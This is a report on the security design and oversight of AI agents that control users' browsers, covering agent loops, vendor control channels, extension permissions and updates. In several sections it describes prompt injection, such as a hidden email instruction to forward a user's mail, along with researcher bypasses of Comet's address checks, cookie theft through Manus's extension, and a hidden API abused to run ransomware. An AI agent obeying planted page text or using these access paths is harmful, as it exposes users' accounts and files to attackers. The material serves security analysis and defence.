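# Security and oversight of AI agents that control a user's web browser

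## How an AI agent operates a browser, and what a browser normally protects

A browser agent is an AI system that reads web pages, clicks, types and moves between sites to carry out a task that a user has described in ordinary language. A user might ask one to compare hotel prices, fill in a school form or copy figures from a sales system into a report. Perplexity's Comet, Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Manus Browser Operator and Google's Gemini in Chrome all do this. The AI model that chooses each action usually runs on the servers of the vendor, the company that supplies the agent, while the actions themselves happen in the user's browser.

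Software testers have automated browsers since before AI agents existed, using tools such as Selenium and Puppeteer, which follow a script that a programmer wrote in advance. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025), a security study from Ben-Gurion University, explains that an agent instead uses a large language model to interpret each page it meets and choose the next step. The agent can therefore work on sites its makers never saw, but nobody has specified in advance which buttons it will press.

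### One task, step by step

Suppose a user wants to return a kettle and needs the order number. The user is already logged in to the shop's website and asks the agent, through its side panel, to find the number. The agent's software collects the content of the current page and sends it to the model with the request. The model returns one instruction, for instance to click the link labelled "Your account". The software clicks the link, and the shop's server returns the account page.

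The software then sends the new page to the model, which responds with an instruction to click "Orders". The next page lists a year of purchases, so the model's next instruction is to type "kettle" into the search box. In the fourth round, the page shows the order number, and the model writes a reply to the user instead of another instruction. This cycle of observing a page, choosing an action and carrying it out is called the agent loop. Shapira and colleagues find the same basic loop in all the types of agent they describe.

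Some agents read a page's Document Object Model (DOM), the browser's structured internal version of the page, in which every button and field is a separate item. Others take a screenshot and use image recognition to find the text and controls. An agent that reads only the DOM can target a button precisely but may miss words inside an image, so some products combine the two methods.

The errand needs only one number, but the model may receive much more. An order page can also carry the user's name, delivery address and other purchases, and a product page carries reviews by strangers. Shapira and colleagues point out that agents take in comments, forum posts and advertisements along with the rest of the page. The model receives all of this alongside the user's request and can confuse page content with the request. Prompt injection is text in a page, email or file that an AI model wrongly treats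 as an instruction. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* gives the example of a user who asks for draft replies to some emails, one of which contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's other emails to an attacker.

### Sessions, origins and permissions

The agent didn't need a password for the kettle errand because the user had already logged in, perhaps weeks earlier. At that login, the shop opened a session, the logged-in state that a website keeps for a user. The browser normally holds its part of the session in a cookie, a small piece of data that a site stores in the browser and that the browser sends back with later requests. The shop's cookie might contain a long random string that the server matches to the user's account, and the browser sends the same string whether a person or a program made the click.

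A logged-in browser is valuable because it may hold open sessions for email, a bank, an employer's systems and a dozen shops, and whoever controls it can act in all of them without knowing any passwords. One-time codes sent to a phone give limited protection, because sites mostly ask for them at login and the user has already logged in. But many banks end a session after a few idle minutes, and some sites ask for the password again before a payment or a change of account details. Email is the most useful account to control, since other sites send their password-reset links there.

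Vendors acknowledge the risk in their documents. In *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, a help page for people leaving its Atlas browser, OpenAI tells users to treat exported cookie and session files as sensitive data. An agent does not need such a file, because it works in the browser where the cookies already are. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025), writing for Google's Chrome security team, warns that a compromised agent can do severe damage in a local browser, where data from the user's logged-in sites could be stolen. Parker adds that the model in Chrome has no direct access to stored passwords, which helps protect accounts the user has logged out of but does little for those still logged in.

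Browsers have a strong defence between websites called the same-origin policy, which stops one origin from reading or changing another origin's content. An origin is the combination of scheme, host and port, so a bank's site and a shop's site are different origins, and so are the encrypted and unencrypted versions of the same site. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, give the standard example of a malicious site open in one tab and a bank in the next. The malicious site cannot read the bank's page or its cookies. Even if it loads the bank's page in a frame, the two pages cannot read each other unless they explicitly allow it.

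The same-origin policy restricts the code that arrives with web pages, but not the user, who can read a balance in one tab and type it into another. An agent works from the user's position and often has good reason to cross between sites. In Parker's example, it collects ingredients on one site and fills a shopping cart on another. But anyone who can mislead the agent gains the same freedom. Roesner and Kohlbrenner, who work at the University of Washington, tested seven products in January and February 2026 and found wide differences in what the model could see and do. In the least restrictive, a malicious page that managed a prompt injection could use the agent to get around the same-origin policy, so the separation between sites depended on the agent's resistance to planted text. The most restrictive products, which passed the model limited information about a page in a fixed format, were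 safer but could do much less.

Extensions are a second, older exception. An extension is a program that a user adds to a browser, such as an ad blocker. Each extension declares permissions, which are powers that the browser grants it. A coupon finder, for example, may have permission to read and change the pages of every shop the user visits. An extension with permission for all sites can read both a bank's page and a gossip forum. Browser makers allow this because password managers and ad blockers could not work otherwise, but it means that an agent built as an extension can start with very broad powers. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cautioned users against Anthropic's extension in particular because it could insert its own code into web pages. They also described Atlas, Comet and Chrome with Gemini as on the riskier side.

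### Where the agent runs

An agent can run as an extension in the user's everyday browser, in a browser the vendor built around the agent, or in a separate browser on the vendor's servers. The vendor usually hosts the model in all three cases. The cases differ in where the browser runs, and therefore in which sessions the agent can use.

| | Extension in the user's own browser | Browser built around an agent | Separate browser in the vendor's cloud |
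|---|---|---|---|
| Logins within reach | Accounts already open in that browser | Accounts the user imports or logs in to there | Accounts the user logs in to there |
| Network address that websites see | The user's own | The user's own | Usually a data centre's |
| Files on the user's computer | Depends on permissions | Depends on the product | No direct access |
| Examples | Claude in Chrome, Manus Browser Operator | Comet, ChatGPT Atlas | Manus Cloud Browser |

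Manus, a company that makes a general-purpose AI agent, offers both a browser extension and a cloud browser. It describes the cloud browser as a clean, isolated workspace that needs no installation and suits most tasks. The extension is for tools that the user is already logged in to, such as a paid research database or a firm's customer records. According to Manus's announcement, websites see a familiar IP address when the extension is used, so the user gets no warnings about unfamiliar logins and no CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to tell people from programs. On the cloud browser's help page, Manus warns that some sites will see a data-centre address, flag the activity as automated or ask for extra verification, and it recommends the extension when this happens often.

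This is sales material, and the promise of no interruptions at all is probably too strong, but it clearly describes a security drawback. Websites treat an unfamiliar address as one sign that somebody has stolen an account. An agent in the user's own browser does not give that sign, whether it is working as intended or somebody has misled it.

The cloud browser's isolation also has limits. After a user logs in to a site there by hand, Manus encrypts and saves the cookies and other login data, with the user's prior consent, and reuses them in later sessions while the login remains valid. Shapira and colleagues call this type of design a semi-stateful remote agent and include OpenAI's earlier Operator agent in the same group. This design exposes fewer accounts because the user has to log in to each one deliberately, but the vendor now holds a working copy of those logins.

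Browsers built around an agent vary the most. When Atlas first opened, OpenAI invited users to import their bookmarks, saved passwords and browsing history, which made it similar to an everyday browser. Anthropic instead put a browser for Claude alone inside its desktop app. According to Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork*, Claude never sees the user's own tabs, bookmarks or passwords, and the user brings logins over one site at a time. Logins for banking, email and single sign-on sites, where one login opens many services, are excluded unless the user chooses to include them. This is close to what Shapira and colleagues call a local clean-browser agent, which starts on the user's machine without the user's cookies.

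Gemini in Chrome fits the scheme less neatly. Google added an agent to a browser in which many people were already logged in to their accounts, so in practice its reach resembles that of an extension. McNeal (2026), in *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*, calls auto browse, the feature through which Gemini acts on pages, a "cloud-based tool", whereas Parker describes an agent working in a tab of the user's local Chrome. The two accounts are compatible if the model runs on Google's servers and the browser runs on the user's computer. Which of the user's accounts are exposed depends on the browser, not on where the model runs.

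### The main products, 2025 to late 2026

Most of these products reached the public within about a year. Anthropic announced Claude in Chrome as a pilot in 2025. OpenAI launched Atlas on 21 October 2025 (Reuters, *OpenAI launches AI browser Atlas*, 2025). It was at first available only on macOS, with the agent function in preview for paying users. Manus announced its extension on 18 November and opened it to all users four days later. In December 2025, Google was still describing Chrome's agent functions as upcoming.

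OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August 2026, less than a year after its launch, and moved its functions into the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. 9to5Mac reported that the desktop app has its own built-in browser, while OpenAI recommends the extension for tasks that need the user's existing Chrome profile or a signed-in session. Findings about Atlas from early 2026 therefore concern a product that OpenAI has since retired, though its successors do much the same work.

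Claude in Chrome went from pilot to general release in 2026 and is now part of every paid Claude plan. It runs only in Chrome on desktop computers. It can act without the user approving each step. By default, an automatic check replaces that approval.

Google added auto browse to Chrome early in 2026 for subscribers to its more expensive AI plans, and brought it to Android in May. The wider Gemini in Chrome assistant reached Britain in July, according to *Google brings Gemini in Chrome to UK users* (Moon, 2026). Auto browse reached Indian desktops in October, according to *Google expands Gemini in Chrome to Android in India* (Cubbins, 2026). On 3 December Google extended it to the cheaper AI Plus plan, but only in the United States and India.

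Perplexity still offers Comet, but in September 2026 it began requiring paid credits for the agent to control the browser. Cubbins (2026), in *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason*, says the change angered existing subscribers. The company still updates the browser, and its updates include an October release for Apple's mobile devices (Cubbins, 2026, *Perplexity updates Comet browser with optimization for iPhone Duo*). On 30 November, Chen (2026) reported a class action over whether Comet's setting for access to browsing history works as it should (*Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*).

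Manus's parent company, Butterfly Effect, began in China and later moved to Singapore. Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025, and a Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that no Chinese ownership interest would remain. Chinese authorities then blocked the purchase on national-security grounds, according to Caixin's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After Meta Deal Collapses* (2026). In August 2026 Manus announced that it would separate from Meta. The separation involved deleting some of the user data generated since the purchase, and Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 12)* (2026) relayed advice that affected users back up their data immediately.

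On 1 September Manus declared itself independent again under its founding team. By then, control of the company had changed twice since November 2025, when some users had already installed its extension. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) reported that Butterfly Effect, the company behind Manus, had raised more than US$500 million by 8 October (the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, and the existing investors Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund also took part.

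## The control channel between the vendor's server and the user's browser

The control channel is the connection that carries actions from the vendor's server to the user's browser, and page content and results back to the server. In the kettle errand, it carried each click to the browser and each new page back.

Commands on the control channel differ from the other data a browser exchanges with the vendor. An ordinary web page often includes code, which the same-origin policy confines to the page's own site, but a command can open a different site and press a button there using the user's session. A chat stream carries text for the user to read, so a wrong answer does no harm until the user acts on it. A software update replaces the program on the user's computer and changes what it can do from then on, whereas a command makes the existing program do something once. Real products mix these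 kinds of traffic. Comet, for instance, sends some commands in the same stream as its chat replies.

In most web traffic, the browser sends a request, the server replies, and the exchange ends. The server cannot start an exchange itself. An agent needs a quicker method, because one task may involve dozens of small commands and results. With server-sent events, the browser makes a single request and the server keeps adding to its reply, which is how a chatbot's answer can appear a few words at a time. This connection is one-way, so the browser must make a separate request to send anything back. A WebSocket is a two-way connection that the browser opens. Either end can then send a message at any time until one of them closes it.

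Chat programs, shared documents and live football scores use the same techniques, so finding one of these connections in a product is weak evidence of a control channel. The connection becomes a control channel when software at the browser's end carries out the instructions it receives.

### One Comet task, message by message

Zenity's *Perplexity Comet*, an undated study from a company that sells security for AI agents, traces a complete task through Perplexity's Comet browser. The model runs on Perplexity's servers. The user types into a side panel, which is a page from Perplexity's website. The browser comes with three extensions, and one, the agent extension, clicks and types. In Zenity's example, the user asks Comet to go to Hacker News, a site that lists links to technology stories, and click the top link.

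1. The side panel sends the user's sentence to Perplexity's server in an ordinary web request.
2. The server keeps its reply open as a one-way stream. The model's reasoning arrives through it as text, and the side panel displays the text as it comes.
3. When the model needs the browser, the same stream delivers a task message. It contains the details of the task and the address for a second connection.
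4. The side panel unpacks the task and hands it to the agent extension through Chrome's internal messaging system. This step stays on the user's computer.
5. The agent extension opens a WebSocket directly to Perplexity's server.
6. The server sends a command to go to Hacker News and another to read the page. The extension collects the page's accessibility tree, a structured outline that browsers also provide to screen readers, and sends it up as text. In this outline each link, button and text box has a reference number.
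7. The model picks out the top link, and the server sends down a click with that link's reference number or its position on the screen. The extension performs the click.
8. The result goes back up the WebSocket. The one-way stream is still open, so the model can use the result in its final answer, after which the stream closes.

Zenity documents the order of the connections. The commands in steps 6 and 7 are those from Zenity's list that this errand would need. Comet could also open the page with a command in the chat stream.

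Comet sends an outline of the page because the full page contains too much for the model to process efficiently. Even so, the same command in an open inbox would upload the senders and subject lines on the screen.

According to Zenity, the side panel shows the agent's tool calls and intermediate results as well as the model's text. But the panel gets these over one connection, while the detailed commands go straight to the extension over the other, the WebSocket. The user therefore seems to be reading the server's report of the commands rather than the commands themselves. Zenity found no mismatch between the two, but nothing in the design it describes guarantees that they match.

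### What the server can request and what the extension refuses

Perplexity's server can use the chat stream to open, close, group and ungroup tabs, fetch the content of an address, or start a longer task like the one above. Once the WebSocket is open, the server can make the browser go to an address, go back or forward, read the page as an outline or plain text, fill in form fields, create tabs and start a nested task. It can also send a batch of low-level actions, such as clicks, drags, scrolls and keystrokes at exact positions on the screen. In one batch Zenity recorded, the extension clicked on a search box, typed "AI" and pressed Enter. Zenity says the model also has access to downloads and file uploads.

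Before the agent extension carries out a command, it checks the address involved. It refuses Chrome's internal pages, including the settings and the password manager, so that a misled agent cannot reconfigure the browser. It also refuses files on the user's computer, certain types of document, any address on Perplexity's block list, and any site the user has excluded in the assistant's settings.

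Zenity calls these checks hard boundaries. They are ordinary program code and give the same result every time, whereas a written instruction to avoid a site works only if the model follows it. A hard boundary should hold even after a prompt injection has succeeded. But these checks control which addresses the agent can visit and do little to limit what it does there. If the user's webmail is an allowed address, the checks don't distinguish between reading a message and deleting it. The user's own list also protects only against risks the user foresaw.

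Perplexity has moved the boundary at least twice. According to VPNCentral's *Perplexity Comet flaw let a calendar invite steer the AI browser*, Perplexity first blocked the agent from opening local files on its own. On 27 January 2026, Zenity found that the agent could still open them through a variant form of address, and Perplexity fixed this on 11 February. The checks in Zenity's architecture study cover both forms of address, so the study probably describes Comet after the February fix.

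### Manus keeps a line open

Comet opens its WebSocket when a task requires it. Manus's extension opened one at startup, according to Mindgard's *Manus Rubra* (2025). Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI systems, examined version 0.0.37 in late November 2025, about a week after the extension's release, and acknowledges that it worked quickly. It likens the extension to malware, but its account of the mechanism doesn't depend on that comparison.

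The extension's background script keeps the connection to Manus's server open and receives commands to visit pages, click and type. It carries them out with the debugger permission, which gives an extension low-level control of browser tabs, including simulated input. Google provides this power mainly for software developers, and its reference page, *chrome.debugger*, lists altering a page's content, debugging its code and monitoring its network traffic among the uses. A second script, which the extension inserts into every page the user visits, can extract an article's main text and convert it to a simpler format. The extension then uploads this text and screenshots to online storage, so much of the page content travels separately from the commands.

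Mindgard's researchers also used the extension to read the cookies of unrelated websites and upload them to a remote address. In that version, Manus's servers could therefore have obtained the logged-in sessions of any site open to the browser. Mindgard does not report that Manus did this.

A standing connection lets a user start a task on Manus's website and have it carried out in the browser without first opening a side panel. But somebody who took over Manus's servers, or perhaps just the user's Manus account, would also have a route into the browser whenever it was running. In Comet, an intruder on the server would have to wait until the user asked for something, which might not take long if the user is a regular one.

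Manus displays a permission prompt before the agent first uses the browser in a conversation. An intruder on the vendor's server could skip this prompt if the server enforces it, but cannot simply skip it if the extension does. Mindgard shows the prompt but does not establish which program enforces it.

Even a persistent connection can fail, because Chrome may suspend an extension's background script after a period of inactivity. Anthropic warns that this can break the connection between Chrome and Claude Code, its programming agent, during long sessions, and that users will have to reconnect manually. To stay reachable from the server, an extension has to keep its script active or reopen the connection.

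### Claude's loop began in the browser and moved to the cloud

Claude's extension originally ran the agent loop on the user's computer instead. *Claude for Chrome Extension Internals (v1.0.56)* (sshh12, 2026), published on 1 March 2026, describes the loop based on a pseudonymous programmer's reading of the extension's code. When the user types a request, code in the side panel builds a prompt and sends it to Anthropic's model service. If the reply contains an action, the extension checks that it has permission, carries out the action and sends the result with its next request. When a reply contains no action, the loop ends and the extension releases its debugger control of the tabs.

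Other descriptions agree. Zenity's *Claude in Chrome*, written after Anthropic opened the beta to all paying users in December 2025, lists a background script, scripts in web pages, a side panel and a connection to Anthropic's model service. Island, which sells a browser for businesses, published *How AI Agents Talk to Your Browser* on 13 July 2026. It calls this arrangement standalone mode and distinguishes it from a collaborative mode, in which other programs on the same computer use the extension's tools.

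The actions in standalone mode still come from Anthropic's servers, so there is a control channel here too, but the server can send them only in response to a request from the extension. The code that checks permissions and decides whether to continue is also on the user's computer. For example, sshh12 found that before clicking or typing, the extension confirms that the tab still shows the same site, in case the page has switched to another site since the model chose the action. The extension also had a faster mode, in which the model replied with batches of one-letter commands and the extension returned a screenshot after each batch.

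The local loop still depended on the server for more than the model. The extension fetched its system prompt, the standing instructions for the model, from Anthropic. Before visiting a site, it also fetched Anthropic's classification of that site, which it kept for only five minutes. Some classes of site were blocked, and for another class the extension had to prompt the user every time. Anthropic could therefore rewrite the instructions or block a site for everybody within minutes, without changing the code on anyone's computer.

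Anthropic has since changed the default. It announced in *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* that the panel would run as a session of Cowork, its agent for longer office tasks. *Claude in Chrome troubleshooting* now describes this as the normal arrangement on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. Organisations on Enterprise plans get it only if an administrator turns it on.

Cowork's own loop also moved. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* placed it on the user's device. The newer *Claude Cowork architecture overview* places it on Anthropic's servers by default, in an isolated temporary workspace that the company creates for each session and destroys afterwards. According to *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*, all new Cowork tasks on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans have run in the cloud since 6 October 2026. Anthropic removed the setting that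 had kept them on the user's computer.

Claude's side panel now runs as a cloud session for most subscribers. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* explains that they can return to the older panel by choosing "Switch back to classic" from a menu. The classic panel is presumably the design that sshh12 and Island described, in which the loop runs in the browser. Some health-care organisations have to keep it because, according to *Claude in Chrome admin controls*, Anthropic doesn't allow cloud sessions under one of its configurations for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law.

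Anthropic's documents are less clear about how a cloud session reaches Chrome. According to the architecture overview, requests pass through the Claude desktop app over a connection that Anthropic manages, and they stop if the app is offline. *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* also lists Claude in Chrome among the features that need the app open. But the getting-started page says the side panel can read the current tab with no extra setup, and Anthropic tells administrators that sessions started on the web or a phone must be connected to a desktop, though "the app doesn't have to be open". The admin-controls page says the extension also connects to the WebSocket service that the desktop app uses, which may explain the difference.

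The extension may be able to receive some commands directly through that service, though this is a guess. If so, a user would have to close Chrome or disable the extension to cut off a cloud session. If every command has to pass through the desktop app, closing the app is enough.

| | Comet | Manus extension 0.0.37 | Claude, classic panel | Claude, Cowork panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the evidence | Probably after 11 February 2026 | Late November 2025 | March to July 2026 | Late 2026 |
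| Where the agent loop runs | Perplexity's servers | Manus's servers | The user's browser | Anthropic's servers |
| How commands arrive | One-way stream, plus a WebSocket for browser tasks | WebSocket open from start-up | Replies to the extension's own requests | Connection managed by Anthropic |
| Where extension updates come from | Perplexity's servers | Chrome Web Store | Chrome Web Store | Chrome Web Store |

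### What the place of the loop changes

A vendor that runs the agent's loop on its own servers can change how the agent plans, what it remembers and when it stops without changing the software on the user's computer. Developers choose this design partly for that reason. Currents' *The anatomy of an agentic browser extension*, a developer's account of building one, describes a backend server that runs the loop, chooses the model and holds the memory, while the extension only clicks, types and reads. The developers can revise settings and business logic through an accompanying web console without going through extension review, the browser store's check before it publishes a new version.

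This speed can help users, because a vendor that learns of a new attack can respond for all of them at once. But the agent may also behave differently for two people with the same version of the extension, or for one person on different days. A security test of the extension reveals little about the part of the system that runs on the vendor's server. With a local loop, more of the agent's behaviour is fixed until the next update, but some can still change, as with Claude, which receives instructions and site classifications from a server.

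Even when the loop runs on the user's computer, web page content must be sent to the model if the model is remote. The version that sshh12 examined could send a page outline of up to 50,000 characters by default, and it also sent the address and title of every tab in the task's group. To find a single button from a description, it sent the full page outline to the model service in a separate request.

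When Cowork runs in the cloud, Anthropic also saves the session to the user's account so that the user can reopen it on other devices. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* warns that anything visible in a working tab enters the conversation through screenshots, and that just opening the side panel leads to a screenshot of the active tab. An automatic safety check can also view the latest screenshot, and Anthropic may keep a copy in its record of the check. When a cloud task needs a file from a folder that the user has connected, Claude fetches a copy, which Anthropic deletes when the user deletes the session, subject to its retention rules.

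Researchers have proposed ways to send less data. *PrivScope* (2026) contrasts systems that use a cloud model throughout a task, revealing more about the user with every call, with a hybrid in which a small model on the device does the planning and routine work. The device contacts the cloud model only when it needs help, and controls what it sends. The paper's test case is finding a medical provider. The user's exact address, calendar and insurance details may help with the booking, but a cloud model can list candidates without most of them. The hybrid design reduces exposure but doesn't eliminate it, because a careless implementation would still send those details.

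*PrivScope* treats the cloud model as untrusted, a stricter assumption than any of these vendors makes about its own service. *In-Browser Agents for Search Assistance* (2026) goes further and runs everything in the browser, including a small language model, so that no data leaves the device. In a three-week study, the system made people's searches more efficient. Helping with searches is a much narrower job than operating any website, so the result does not show that a model of that size could replace the ones behind Comet or Claude.

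Where the loop runs also determines how much an outsider can check. An extension's code sits on the user's computer, and everything that Zenity, Mindgard and sshh12 learned about these products began with reading it. Reading it takes skill, and Mindgard had to run Manus's compressed code through several tools to make it legible. A reader can work out from the code when the agent must ask permission and what ends a task if the loop is local. If the loop is remote, the code still shows which commands the extension will accept, but the logic that decides when to send them stays on the server.

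Comet was harder to inspect than an ordinary extension in one respect, because its list of extensions was incomplete. eSecurity Planet's *Hidden Comet Browser API Allowed Dangerous Local Command Execution* reported that SquareX, another browser-security company, found two built-in extensions missing from the list, one for analytics and one for the agent. Perplexity disputed SquareX's demonstration of an attack. According to Help Net Security's *Security gap in Perplexity’s Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks* (2025), a spokesperson said the video showed a person doing by hand what SquareX attributed to the agent. SquareX answered that Perplexity had misread its claim. Perplexity's quoted reply did not address the unlisted extensions.

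Businesses lose a source of evidence when the loop moves to the cloud. Many run monitoring software on employees' computers, and Anthropic tells administrators that this software cannot observe cloud sessions because they run entirely elsewhere. But Anthropic now includes Cowork activity in the Compliance API, a data feed that organisations can use for audits, whereas the older architecture article said no such record existed. An organisation may well learn more from this feed than it did before, but it now depends on the vendor to provide the data.

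### Updates as a second route to control

A vendor can also change what happens in the browser by updating the extension. In principle, a command from the server can use only the functions that the installed code supports, so Perplexity's server cannot make Comet's agent open the password manager while the address check is in place. An update, however, can add functions or remove that check.

Some commands blur this distinction. The version of Claude's extension that sshh12 read had a tool that ran JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, inside the current page. A tool like this lets the model supply new code in the middle of a task without an update, although the code runs in the page and does not alter the extension.

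Zenity found that Comet's three extensions are absent from the Chrome Web Store and update themselves from Perplexity's own servers, so Perplexity decides when new code reaches users and no store reviews it. The extensions from Manus and Anthropic come through the store, where Google reviews new versions before Chrome installs them automatically. If a new version requests a permission that requires a new warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts. This protects users from an extension that starts with few permissions and later requests more. It offers less protection against one that already has the debugger permission and access to every site, as Manus's did in November 2025, because that extension has few further permissions to request.

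The Claude extension is updated often. It was at version 1.0.56 when sshh12 described it in March 2026, and Extension Auditor's *Claude Chrome extension security report* lists version 1.0.105 on 4 November. Anthropic seems to have skipped some version numbers, but this still suggests roughly one release a week. Few users could review changes at that rate, and published analyses soon become outdated.

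Refusing updates would be a poor defence because they also deliver repairs. On 11 February 2026, Perplexity released a fix that Comet users needed, 15 days after Zenity found the gap. But users who accept automatic updates also trust whoever later controls the vendor. When Manus changed hands, the new owners' code could reach people who already had its extension without a reinstall.

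## How a browser agent differs from remote-access malware

A remote-access trojan is a program that appears harmless but gives an attacker control of the victim's computer. It connects to the attacker's server, waits for commands and sends back what it collects. The browser agents Comet and Manus use control channels that work in much the same way, and in late November 2025 Mindgard argued that this resemblance matters.

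### Mindgard's argument

Manus's extension already had more than 40,000 users when Mindgard examined it. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The extension keeps a connection open to a remote server, which can send it commands.
2. The extension can see every site the user visits.
3. It can click and type as the user in every account that is logged in.
4. Software that does all this fits the historical definition of a remote-access trojan.
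5. The main difference between the extension and a malicious program is the vendor's intent and branding, since the technical design is the same.
6. Security teams should therefore judge the design by the standard they apply to malware.

Mindgard does not fully spell out the last step of its argument. It warns that accepting this design because a vendor calls it an agent could weaken standards that security teams have built over decades. It adds that other companies besides Manus use the design.

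The evidence for steps 1 to 3 is solid, at least for version 0.0.37. Mindgard found the connection and the permissions in the extension's code, and its test with other sites' cookies confirmed how far the permissions reached. Mindgard also ran an automated tool that gave the extension a risk score of 100 out of 100, but the score adds little evidence because it seems to be based on the same permissions.

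Step 4 is weaker. The *trojan horse* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a trojan as a program that appears useful but also has a hidden and potentially malicious function. Manus advertises remote control of the browser as the purpose of its extension. Mindgard acknowledges that Chrome displays the permissions before installation, but complains that almost no user understands what they mean in combination. That may well be true, but it is a different problem from hiding the function.

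The anti-spyware industry faced a similar problem twenty years ago, because legitimate monitoring tools and spyware often used the same techniques. The Register (2005) reported that the Anti-Spyware Coalition, an alliance of software companies, security firms and consumer groups, had agreed to define spyware as software that lacked appropriate user consent or impaired users' control over matters such as privacy, security and the choice of programs on their computers. Under this definition, a technique alone does not make a program spyware. But publishing a list of permissions is not enough for a vendor to avoid the label, because users must also keep control.

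Step 5 therefore leaves out whether the vendor discloses what its software does and whether users can stop it. Outsiders can check both, but they can rarely observe the vendor's intent.

### Manus's case

Manus does not appear to have replied to Mindgard directly. It had already made its case in its announcement of 18 November, about a week before Mindgard's post, and repeats it on its current help page, *Browser Operator*. According to Manus, the user authorises each session, and the agent then works in a dedicated tab, inside a tab group named after the task, where the user can watch or take over with a click. Manus also says that it logs every action and that closing the tab stops the task. In an FAQ, it adds that users can revoke access at any time and that the agent neither needs nor sees their passwords.

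A trojan offers none of these controls, but some of them are narrower than they sound. Mindgard confirmed that the agent opens a separate tab group, but noted that one authorisation covers the whole conversation and that the tabs work in the background. Manus also promotes starting tasks from a phone while the computer is on somewhere else, so there may be nobody watching the tab. Closing the tab stops the task, but Manus does not say that it also closes the extension's connection to the server. The claim about passwords is probably true, but it is limited reassurance when the browser is already logged in to many accounts.

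The Chrome Web Store listing for *Manus AI Browser Operator* also states that the agent operates only in the tab the user assigns. This is presumably true of ordinary tasks, but Mindgard's cookie test showed that the extension's permissions in version 0.0.37 went well beyond that tab. The extension had reached version 0.0.57 by May 2026, so Manus may have narrowed the permissions since.

### Four comparisons

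In a help-desk session, a technician connects to a customer's computer, sees the screen and moves the pointer. This meets most of Mindgard's technical description, but few people would call it malware. BetaNews' *Coalition Posts Spyware Risk Guidelines* quotes the Anti-Spyware Coalition's view that remote control can be beneficial with proper notice, consent and control. The coalition's example was remote technical support. The customer asked for help, can watch the pointer move and can disconnect at the end of the call. But fraudsters who pose as support staff often persuade victims to install the same commercial software. In those cases the technology is identical, as Mindgard says, and the customer's main protection is knowing who is connecting.

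A managed work laptop gives its user much less control. The employer's administrators can remotely install programs, change settings and erase the disk. The employee sees little of this and usually cannot remove the management software, and the power to revoke access belongs to the employer. People generally accept this because the employer owns the laptop and tells staff that it is managed. A vendor whose agent works in someone's personal browser can't rely on that justification.

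Browsers that update themselves make it harder to find a simple test that separates legitimate software from malware. The maker can replace any part of the program, most users never learn what changed, and a user who refuses updates becomes less safe. People still have good reason to trust the process, because the maker is known and distributes largely the same code to everyone. A researcher who finds something suspicious in one copy has probably found it in millions. Commands to a browser agent differ for every user and task, so researchers have no common set to examine.

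Malicious extensions with similar connections are the closest comparison. Unit 42, the threat-research group at Palo Alto Networks, reported 18 high-risk AI extensions to Google, which removed some and warned the owners of others about policy violations. One posed as a tool for letting AI control the browser, with a promise of "100% local processing" in its store listing. It requested the debugger permission and access to every site, connected to a remote server and accepted more than 30 kinds of command, including form filling and screenshots.

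In that case the victim had installed the extension, accepted its permissions and clicked a button marked "Connect". A record of these steps would look much like consent, and the extension's permissions closely resemble those of Manus's extension. But the publisher lied about where the data went and who could send commands, so the victim had not agreed to what happened.

| | Help-desk session | Managed work laptop | Self-updating browser | Malicious extension | Manus's extension |
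|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known publisher or operator | Yes, if the customer made the call | The employer | The browser maker | Often a misleading name | Butterfly Effect |
| Disclosed powers | Yes | Usually, in a staff policy | In general terms | No, or falsely | Yes, in broad terms |
| Visible activity | Yes | Little | Little | Little or none | A task tab, if somebody is watching |
| Bounded scope | One session | The whole laptop | The whole browser | Often every site | Every site, in version 0.0.37 |
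| Who can revoke access | The customer | The employer | The user, by changing browser | The user, after discovering the deception | The user |

In the table, the legitimate cases differ from the malicious extension in having an identifiable publisher and honest disclosure. People accept managed laptops and self-updating browsers that lack visible activity, limited scope and easy revocation, so these three features don't separate legitimate software from malware. They mainly limit the damage when something goes wrong, and they matter more for an agent that can act in a user's bank account than for most other software.

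Users cannot always tell from the store who published an extension. eWeek's *Fake AI Chrome Extensions Exposed 260,000 Users, Targeting Gmail* describes 30 extensions that had different names and brands but shared the same code and servers. Several had the store's "Featured" label, which Manus's extension also has. Microsoft investigated other extensions, installed about 900,000 times in total, that imitated AI assistants and collected users' chat histories.

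Even an honest store listing can be out of date. Stanciuc (2026), in *'Independent company': Manus leaves Meta after China block*, reports that Chinese regulators had forbidden foreign investment in Manus by April 2026. A month later, the store listing still described the agent as "from Meta" while naming Butterfly Effect as the developer.

### Comet's hidden extensions

Comet, by contrast, had a known publisher, so the dispute about it in November 2025 was mainly over disclosure. SquareX had found that Comet's list of extensions omitted its analytics and agent extensions, which users could not turn off. SquareX's *Comet's MCP API Allows AI Browsers to Execute Local Commands* describes a Model Context Protocol (MCP) interface through which the agent extension could run programs on the user's computer. MCP is a standard way of connecting AI systems to outside tools and data.

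Browsers normally prevent extensions from accessing the rest of the computer. According to SiliconANGLE's *SquareX warns hidden API in Perplexity’s Comet browser enables full device takeover* (2025), Perplexity's limited documentation explained the purpose of the Comet API but did not disclose that the browser's built-in extensions had permanent access to it and could start programs without the user's permission. SquareX reported no evidence that Perplexity was misusing this access. To show what an attacker might do, its researchers manually installed a fake version of Comet's analytics extension and used it to run ransomware.

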